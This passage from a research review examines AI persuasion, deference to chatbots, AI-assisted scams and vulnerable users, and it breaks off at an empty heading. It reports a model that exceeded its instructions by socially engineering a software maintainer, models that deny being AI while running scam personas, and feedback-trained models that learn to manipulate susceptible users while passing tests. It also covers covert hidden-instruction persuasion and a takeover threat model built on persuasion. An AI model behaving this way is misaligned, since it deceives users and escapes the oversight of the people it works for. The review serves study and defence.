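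The escalation doesn't prove that the consultants gave in, and an AI should defend a correct analysis. But the AI also defended incorrect ones. This seems to contradict the evidence that models give way when a user keeps pressing for a wrong answer. The difference may be that those users proposed their own answer, while the consultants questioned work the AI had already done. Either way, an AI's reaction to a challenge is weak evidence of whether it was right.

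### What an experiment on deference needs

People who defend deferring to AI can reply that AI models are often right, so people who follow them will often be right too. To test this, researchers need to know how accurate people are when they work alone, when they receive correct AI advice, and when they receive incorrect AI advice. For example, an AI might get 80 of 100 questions right, while people working alone get 60 right and do equally well on the questions the AI gets right and those it gets wrong.

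| How people use the AI | Correct answers where the AI is right (80 questions) | Correct answers where the AI is wrong (20 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Follow it on a random half of questions | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Copy it every time | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Follow it selectively | 76 | 10 | 86 |

If an experiment gave people only wrong advice, even selective use would look harmful, because it lowers their score on those questions from 12 to 10. If researchers measured only the total score, copying would look sensible, because 80 is better than 60, and they wouldn't see that people had stopped catching errors. Researchers also need the score without AI, because people often agree with correct advice when they would have been right anyway.

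Shaw and Nave (2026) collected all three measurements in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They study what they call cognitive surrender, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) defines as the uncritical acceptance of AI's answers in place of one's own reasoning. They gave participants puzzles in which the answer that comes quickly to mind is wrong. For example, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one.

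People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. When it was right, they were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, and when it was wrong, about 15 points less accurate, according to *The AI Mind Trick*, a newsletter article. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports accuracy of roughly 31 per cent with wrong advice. Together, these figures imply accuracy of about 46 per cent for people working alone and 71 per cent with correct advice. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its advice was wrong.

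These figures partly support the defenders. The chatbot was wrong half the time, yet people who could use it averaged about 51 per cent, slightly better than those who could not. Used in the same way, any chatbot that was right on more than about 38 per cent of such puzzles would improve people's overall scores. People also seem to have used some judgement. If they had gained 25 points from correct advice by copying the chatbot on a random share of puzzles, they would have lost about 21 points from wrong advice, but they lost only 15. They must have consulted it more when they needed help, or rejected some of its mistakes. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* quotes Shaw and Nave themselves as saying that surrender "is not inherently irrational".

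In a later experiment, researchers deliberately used a model that usually got the questions wrong, so that relying on it could not help. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people with the AI answered correctly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people without it. The share who admitted they didn't know fell from 44 per cent to 3 per cent. This second change may be more serious, because people who realise they don't know the answer can look for it elsewhere.

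The choice of model ensured that deference would reduce people's accuracy, but deferring was not necessarily unreasonable, since people who had found other chatbots reliable had some grounds for trusting this one. Still, when the researchers offered money for good answers, accuracy rose to 16 per cent, so some people could have done better by making more effort. Bad advice can also influence people after they stop receiving it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI went on to reproduce its bias without it.

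### When nothing is wrong with the answer

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who scored well on reasoning tests or enjoyed hard thinking were better at rejecting wrong answers. People can therefore protect themselves somewhat when they can work out the correct answer, but this ability was of little use to the analysts, whose choices had no correct answer. KIberblick points out that a reviewer looking for errors would find nothing wrong with those choices. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, adds that an analysis can contain correct code and calculations and still depend on decisions its author barely considered.

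The agent may nevertheless have improved the analysts' work. Eleven other analysts did the task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with the agent. It also reports that the median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. But 55 per cent of 11 is only six people, and according to 新智元 these analysts chose to work without AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the benefit is real, an analyst who rejected the agent to stay independent could produce a worse analysis.

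A defensible suggestion does little harm when one analyst accepts it, but the harm grows when many people consult the same model. When the agent was not assigned a preference, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of test runs. If 20 teams studied similar farm services without AI, perhaps 12 would measure the harvest per hectare and 8 per dollar spent, and anyone comparing their reports could see how much the result depended on the measure. If all 20 used the same agent, nearly all might choose the same measure, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Having a second analyst check the work adds little protection if both analysts have consulted the same agent.

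## The view that protection should go first to people at higher risk

Nearly everyone responds to fluent claims, friendliness, agreement and confident advice, but this does most people little harm. On this view, protection should start with the much smaller group who suffer the most serious harm because an AI system exploits their youth, old age, grief or isolation.

People can be at higher risk without being more gullible than others. Suppose a false investment tip fools 5 per cent of people at every age. A 30-year-old who loses $2,000 can earn it back, but a 78-year-old who loses the savings she lives on cannot. She therefore needs more protection, and even more if someone targets people like her.

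### How scammers choose their victims

In romance-baiting, a scammer poses as a friend or lover for weeks before steering the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people from inside scam operations, many of them trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work.

Workers start by messaging strangers in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number. In the first few conversations, they find out the person's age, job, family background and investment experience. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep raising doubts, and continue with those who seem lonely and trusting. Low-level workers build the friendship, then senior staff take over to extract the money.

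Professional scammers evidently think people differ enough in susceptibility to make screening them worthwhile. But they also screen because labour is scarce and each worker can keep up only so many friendships. If an AI could befriend everyone at almost no cost, scammers would have less reason to be selective, and the harm might spread to people they now ignore.

In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of staff made first contact with targets and befriended them, mostly through scripted text. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies. Gressel and colleagues heard of no scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper.

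That obstacle may be disappearing. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) studied AI-run romance scams in a simulated online environment. Agents built on mid-sized open models, which anyone can download, cut the cost by more than 90 per cent compared with human labour. Very small models weren't capable enough and the leading models' safeguards held, but scammers can use mid-sized models instead.

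### A week of texting with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could win people's trust, comparing it with people recruited from a university and given six hours of training. Press reports in August 2026, such as Prada's *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, described these recruits as human scammers, but experienced criminals might have done better.

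The 22 participants, most of them graduates, believed the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days they texted two strangers on WhatsApp, each for at least 15 minutes a day. One was a human and the other was an AI agent, running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with instructions to deny being an AI. The agent's software broke replies into short bursts, added typos and delays, and revived the conversation after long silences. Both strangers followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the friendship platonic, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

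Forty-six per cent of participants (about ten people) did as the AI asked, and 18 per cent (about four) did as the human asked. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. Some briefly suspected it was an AI, but nearly all of them decided it was human.

The difference in trust is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the difference in compliance is less certain. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3 per cent of the time if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, and about 18 per cent of the time if none of them did. The requests also differed, with the AI recommending a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out.

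Gressel and colleagues had screened out people in severe distress, so these participants were not an especially vulnerable group, yet nearly half complied with the request to install an app. The researchers suggest that more vulnerable people could be at greater risk, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

Existing safeguards offered little protection. Gressel and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same human persona and asked them in five different ways whether they were AI, 20 times each. The models denied it every time. Three filters that scan messages for harmful content also failed to correctly identify any of 250 simulated romance scams, in which the messages are simply friendly until someone asks for money. One of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, did flag 98 per cent of simulated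 tax scams, though these contain threats.

### Phishing and older adults

Phishing is a quicker fraud, in which an email tricks someone into opening a link or giving away a password. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 108 older volunteers in California up to three AI-written emails each. Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked on a link. One of them, a retired physician aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam before his bank declined the transaction.

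The 11 per cent is hard to interpret because Heiding and Lermen sent no emails to younger people and none written by humans. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites rates of about 9 to 20 per cent for people in phishing simulations generally, which would make these volunteers' rate typical. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a study of 101 people, AI-written emails based on research into the recipient had a click rate of 54 per cent, as did emails by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for control emails. How well an email fits its recipient may therefore matter more than the recipient's age, though the experiments are too different for a firm comparison.

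Older people's losses are nevertheless severe. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that about 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, an average of roughly $33,000 each. The total includes fraud that involved no AI. It also partly reflects how much money older people have, so it is better evidence of how much they can lose than of how easily they are fooled.

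### Learning what people would rather hide

A chatbot or its operator has to learn about someone's circumstances before exploiting them. The UK AI Security Institute tested this with games of deception in which 16,000 people talked to a partner who might be an AI. Participants had an incentive to keep their information secret if the partner was an AI. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen called the models "superhuman" at extracting the secrets but did not give their success rates. A game also differs from ordinary life, where people may guard a health problem more carefully than a secret assigned by a researcher, or may not realise that they should guard it.

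People often volunteer personal information. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that chatbots designed to collect personal data led users to reveal up to 12.5 times more of it.

An AI may not need to talk to someone to profile them. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from sources anyone can search online. It answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts as well as professional investigators, at one-eighteenth of the cost. In one case, it worked out a home address from an email domain that contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name. In another, it uncovered an affair from the overlapping dates of two relationships.

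AI may not make scammers less selective, because profiling potential victims costs little. Scammers could approach everyone and still save their most elaborate efforts for people who have just lost a spouse or inherited a house.

Some people are targets because of their position rather than any personal difficulty. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that went beyond its instructions while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. It tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code through social engineering, meaning psychological tricks. Most lists of vulnerable people wouldn't include software maintainers, but deceiving one can harm everyone who uses the software.

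### Teenagers and the Character.AI cases

Most experiments on persuasion and attachment recruit adults. Evidence about minors comes largely from surveys, test accounts and lawsuits. These can show what children are exposed to and where protections fail, but not how much a chatbot changes a child's judgement.

Exposure to AI companions is high among American teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month.

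In October 2026, researchers set up four ChatGPT accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds and linked each to a parent's account. They judged 49 of ChatGPT's 120 initial answers harmful, according to *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* by the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026). The questions were deliberately risky, so this proportion is a poor guide to teenagers' ordinary conversations. The parent accounts in the UK and Ireland received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. Those in the United States and Canada had received nothing five days after the test ended. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often the alerts fail, but the test shows that parents can't take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well.

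The best-known lawsuit against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the company's chatbot drew him into an emotional and sexual relationship and contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. Judges assume the alleged facts are true at that stage, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot contributed to his death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

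Character.AI, which had faced other lawsuits over the deaths of minors, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Brinsa describes a conversation, quoted in a public bankruptcy filing, between one of the company's characters and a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. The character claimed to be 21. After a filter blocked a message in a sexual exchange, the character tried to move the supposed child to a private chat, saying "no one can see us". The conversation shows that the app's filter could fail with an apparent child, but not how often it did.

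### A model that learned whom to mislead

A chatbot can single out susceptible people even if nobody intends it to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a small model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model talked to simulated users who gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained it to produce more of the replies users liked and fewer of those they disliked, then repeated the process several times.

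In one setting, users treated the chatbot as a therapist and told it about temptations such as taking drugs. Some users approved of sound advice, while others, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The model received background information about each user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the rest were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

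Such a model is hard to detect. If an auditor reads 50 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, there is a 36 per cent chance that none involves a user from the susceptible 2 per cent. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety training improved test scores but did little to change the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

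In real use, models aren't given a note implying that a user is gullible, though a long conversation might reveal it. Since the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o update has shown that user ratings can help push a widely used model towards flattery, but not that they lead it to target particular users. A model that flattered only the most receptive users would probably provoke fewer complaints than that update did.

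### Are some people easier to sway?

The case for starting with particular groups would be stronger if their members were also easier to influence. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 students with 74 people aged 65 to 83. Participants considered two dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one other person, by pulling a switch in one dilemma and by pushing a man off a footbridge in the other. After they answered, ChatGPT argued for the opposite side.

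In the switch dilemma, 32 per cent of participants changed sides, as did 37 per cent in the footbridge dilemma. Older people moved significantly further than students in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, older people with lower scores on a cognitive test were more likely to switch to ChatGPT's side. People who had been unsure of their answer or had found the question difficult were also more likely to change sides, but general trust in AI and experience of using it did not predict who would.

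The study provides only modest evidence about age. It could reliably detect only a very large difference in how often the groups changed sides, such as 50 per cent against 78 per cent. Everyone received a counterargument, so some people may have changed their answer simply because they considered the question twice. No participant reported a history of dementia, so the study left out some of the older people likely to need protection most.

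Education and expertise don't reliably protect people either. Neither consistently protected the data analysts in Anthropic's small experiment, although strong reasoners were better at rejecting wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. At least one man with no history of mental illness has also been drawn into delusional conversations.

Tamura and colleagues' result about uncertainty may be more useful than the one about age, because anyone can be temporarily unsure. A 30-year-old facing an unfamiliar diagnosis may be easier to sway than a 75-year-old discussing the subject she taught for decades.

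### The cost of finding people at risk

Even if some people are at much higher risk, someone has to identify them before giving them special protection. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 10,000 are in serious danger of exploitation, and a detector recognises 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 8,000 people who are in danger and 49,500 who are not, so only about one flagged person in seven would need help. It would also miss 2,000 people who are in danger. Those errors are tolerable if the chatbot only offers a helpline number, but not if the company locks people's accounts or calls their relatives.

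A system that detects people at higher risk would need to infer loneliness, grief, debt or confusion from their conversations, and scammers look for much the same things. If a company compiled a list of these people to protect them, the list would also be useful to anyone who wanted to exploit them, including the company's own marketing department.

The Character.AI bankruptcy shows that a promise about such data may not outlast the company that made it. Brinsa reports that one bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the app and users' chat histories, provided the records could be transferred without asking users for consent again. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats. In early December, another bid of more than $32 million won the auction, subject to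 court approval. Character.AI said when announcing the result that user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

Age is easier to check than loneliness, because a company can do it without reading anyone's conversations. However, children can lie about their age, and a stricter check may require adults to hand over identity documents.

Some measures protect people at risk without identifying them. A bank can question an unusual payment whoever sends it, and a chatbot can respond to a mention of suicide without keeping a file on the user. If a company stopped rewarding its model for encouraging drug use, that would protect the susceptible 2 per cent along with everyone else.

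## The view that the danger is overstated, and how experiments compare with ordinary use

In almost all the experiments on AI persuasion, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot. Outside a study, nobody has to listen to a chatbot argue for a policy such as road charges. Some political scientists and communication researchers think this difference makes much of the alarm unjustified.

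### Why sceptics expect small effects

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has long argued that people are less gullible than they seem, because they compare what they hear with what they already believe and discount sources they have no reason to trust. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that fears of generative AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation are overblown. One of their reasons, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, is that personalised messages have little effect on most recipients because people don't pay attention to them.

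Simon now accepts that AI can persuade people, but calls this the "easy" part compared with getting their attention or, harder still, shifting a view they already hold. Simon cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that persuading a voter with AI costs a campaign $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Since an AI can talk for almost nothing, the saving should have been much larger if talking were the main expense. Hackenburg and colleagues described people's willingness to sustain demanding political conversations as a "critical bottleneck".

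Sceptics also point to the record of earlier campaigns. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments on American general elections and found that contact from campaigns changed few people's minds. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that generative AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many had predicted. The 2024 elections are weak evidence about later ones, because chatbots have since become more capable and more widely used. Nobody can tell from an election result alone whether a chatbot moved the vote by a percentage point.

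### Eight weeks of covert argument

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were too clumsy to go unnoticed, but a company could try something subtler. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well that would work.

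They built a chatbot app with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. It ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For four weeks, people used it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Those who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks:

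- 1,422 people had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- 1,106 people, the control group, had the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also had the unmodified chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

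The chatbot's hidden instruction was to mention basic income only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and to argue for it in one or two sentences. Someone asking how to budget on irregular shifts might receive a budget and a remark that a basic income would make lean months easier. Velez and colleagues chose the subject because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money.

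| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Increase in feeling that it was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

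The covert effect is small and barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from about 0 to 0.07 SD. The weekly surveys showed no sign that it grew over time.

The timing of the measurements favoured the overt conversation, because people answered the questions immediately after it, whereas some had last heard the covert argument weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect would have lasted. If the overt effect faded by about 85 per cent, as the AI's effect did after the contest with expert humans, it would fall to about 0.05 SD, although the covert effect would presumably fade too.

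Some evidence suggests that the covert effect faded. About a quarter of participants had a conversation that offered an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, and among them the effect was 0.10 SD. It was 0.06 SD among those who had such a conversation in the last seven days. However, participants' own behaviour determined which groups they were in, so recency may not explain the difference.

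### Few openings and weak arguments

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economic news story to the app's daily digest and put suggested questions about the economy on its home page. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had encountered the topic. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4 per cent of their conversations.

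Low exposure explains only part of the weak effect. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60 per cent partly because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing that side.) If the hidden instruction influenced people only through those arguments, dividing the average effect by this share gives the effect on the people it reached:

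effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The paper's own figure, calculated before rounding, is 0.068 SD. The overt conversation's effect was about five times as large. Limited exposure therefore halved the covert effect, but the weakness of the argument reduced it more. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. That fits the earlier evidence that chatbots persuade by making many claims.

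Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to make it more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but the attitudes of the first group moved no further. Both averages are small, so we can infer little from them about the effect of dozens of such conversations.

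In a less reassuring test from the same study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot during the four weeks of familiarisation. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to be either favourable or balanced. People who talked to the favourable version ended up 0.17 SD more positive about social media, and were still 0.10 SD more positive three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore have a larger and fairly lasting effect when people are already discussing the subject, although these participants were paid to discuss it.

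### Did people notice?

The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers.

Most people probably noticed nothing, however. The average rating for "trying to persuade me" rose by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, as it would if about one person in eight moved up by one point and everyone else gave the same rating. Trust in the chatbot did not detectably fall, and neither did the number of messages people sent, although they were paid to use it. The consent form had also mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information, so ordinary users might be less alert.

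### What a determined company could do differently

Some features of the study made persuasion easier than usual. Attitudes to basic income are relatively easy to change, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The volunteers were also unusual, since the researchers emailed nearly five million voters and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled.

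Other features of the study may have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained, participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and the models had no post-training for persuasion. But even the largest gain from such training in the 2025 experiments, 51 per cent, would raise the covert effect only from 0.034 to about 0.05 SD. A company would probably gain more by having the chatbot argue at greater length or raise the subject more often, but users would notice either more easily.

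Even a one-point shift could decide a close election. Suppose 30 per cent of voters use the same chatbot, and it moves one in a hundred of them from one candidate to the other. The first candidate loses 0.3 points and the second gains 0.3, enough to reverse a result of 50.2 to 49.8. But the study can't establish that a shift of this size would occur, because its estimate of one percentage point has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7.

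### How often people bring up politics

A chatbot is most likely to influence someone's politics when they raise the subject themselves. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that politics made up about half a per cent of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in April and May 2026, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Only 3 per cent of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

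Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 5.75 per cent of conversations in one week in September, mainly because it also counts public policy and social issues. Elections and voting accounted for 0.51 per cent of conversations, and requests for advice on whom or what to vote for 0.01 per cent.

On Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, but in less prominent contests, such as those for judges or on ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide. The sceptics rely partly on people's resistance to changing views they already hold, but few voters have a view about a county judge, so this argument is weaker for such contests.

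Counting conversations also understates how many people ask AI about elections, because someone may do so once among hundreds of other requests. Surveys cited in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that between 8 and 40 per cent of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked.

The project also asked 160 ChatGPT users in five states to put the same election questions to their own accounts just before the midterms, first with the chatbot's memory on and then with it off. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice gave an outright recommendation. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 SD, mainly through what they emphasised. These results are preliminary and do not measure the effect on voters, but such a lean would be more likely to harden opinions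 than to change them.

### How often conversations go badly wrong

The sceptics' argument about scarce attention applies best to subjects a chatbot has to introduce, and less well to a quarrel or a medical worry, since people raise those themselves and want an answer.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to estimate how common disempowerment was in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone when it leaves them with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mainly rated each conversation's potential to cause disempowerment.

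The most common severe problem was the potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion of being watched. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048 per cent, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it.

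These averages include much routine work. About 40 per cent of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment. The figure was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The risk to someone asking about a marriage is therefore much higher than the overall rate, though "moderate" potential includes fairly ordinary behaviour, such as supporting a questionable belief.

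About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs that it had actually happened were more common when the user was attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This gives some support to the views that stress attachment and deference. However, the same language model rated both the user's attachment and the outcome from the same transcript, so one rating may have influenced the other.

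OpenAI has published a rate for people rather than conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At the time, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025):

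0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

The figure of 1.2 million is uncertain because detectors make mistakes. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who were not unusually attached, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The method could also miss many people who are attached, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. A rate from October 2025 is also a poor guide to the present because the models and their users have changed.

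The sceptics are right that these problems affect a small share of users in a given week, though attachment can grow with longer use.

### The case for expecting superhuman persuasion

Some researchers accept that AI has had little effect on public opinion so far but expect this to change. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) ranks current models above professional persuaders but below the best human persuaders in laboratory conversations. In the real world, Linch places them only between average people and professionals. Linch points out that AI has spread no faster in industries that depend on persuasion than in other office work, whereas programmers adopted it very quickly.

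Linch uses "superhuman persuasion" to mean ability well beyond that of the best humans on several important dimensions. Such ability would not require hypnosis or irresistible arguments. Linch's examples are an AI much better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. Such an AI might change what people expect others to do as well as what they believe. It could, for example, convince each of a country's generals that the others support a coup, which might make the coup succeed.

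Linch considers this ability important to many of the most likely ways AI systems could seize power. Even without a takeover, it could spread false beliefs while societies face difficult decisions about AI, or lock in people's preferences before they have thought them through.

If Linch is right, the eight-week experiment tested the wrong thing. Making a passing remark to thousands of voters is very different from spending months persuading a few powerful people, who might ask the AI for advice every day. The AI would already have their attention, and the average effect on the public would be a poor measure of the danger.

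A sceptic could answer that the most successful human persuaders also benefited from luck and circumstances, so their achievements don't show that greater skill would bring much greater influence. The evidence on current models is also mixed. The AI's lead over coached debaters seems to have come from how much it could say rather than from exceptional insight, and more text may do little to persuade a busy general. Linch has also become somewhat less confident that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can fully automate AI research.

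### Findings that would count against each side

The sceptics' case would be much weaker if a similar field experiment with a model trained to persuade moved people's attitudes by, say, 0.2 SD without their noticing or using the model less. Evidence that small effects accumulate over a year would also weaken it. Researchers could also study voters who ask about an obscure ballot measure. If a slightly different choice of true facts changed many of their votes, models could affect close contests even though such requests are rare. Researchers would need to use a mock ballot or a measure already decided, because running that experiment during a real campaign could change the result.

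The sceptics' case would also be weaker if harm were becoming more common in ordinary conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That increase could reflect a change in who gives feedback, so rating random samples of conversations in the same way every few months would be a firmer test.

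The case for superhuman persuasion would be weaker if models much more capable than today's did no better than skilled humans at winning people over across weeks of contact, or if sales teams, fundraisers and diplomats had access to such models for years and gained little. Failures by today's models are weaker evidence against it, because Linch's claim is about future models. To make the claim testable, its supporters would have to say in advance how capable a model must be to outperform the best human persuaders outside the laboratory.

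## Can warnings, training and tools let users protect themselves?

If people can learn to resist a kind of influence, they need less outside protection from it. Researchers have tried warning people before a conversation, training them in how chatbots work, and giving them software that flags manipulation as it happens. Each approach has reduced AI's influence in at least one short experiment, though some versions had no effect.

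### Recognition and inoculation

The persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, suggests why such defences might work. It holds that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them become more critical of it. For example, a shopper would judge a stranger's advice more critically after learning that the stranger works for the shop. On this theory, a warning should help only if it gives people information they hadn't already guessed.

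The second theory is inoculation. William McGuire argued in 1961 that people who meet a weakened form of an argument can prepare defences against the full version, as a vaccine prepares the body for an infection. They first have to realise that their view is open to attack, and then practise answering the attack. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes how later researchers applied the idea to misinformation. One team ran 90-second videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube adverts, reaching about 5.4 million users at roughly five cents a view. Viewers became better at identifying the techniques.

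People can recognize a persuasive technique and still be swayed by it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation helped people spot emotional manipulation. It helped them tell true claims from false ones only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

Komissarov proposes inoculating people against chatbots by letting them experience the failures, arguing that a student fooled by an invented citation learns more than one only told that chatbots invent them. The evidence is informal observation of Komissarov's own students, and Komissarov describes the application to AI as untested.

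### A warning before the conversation

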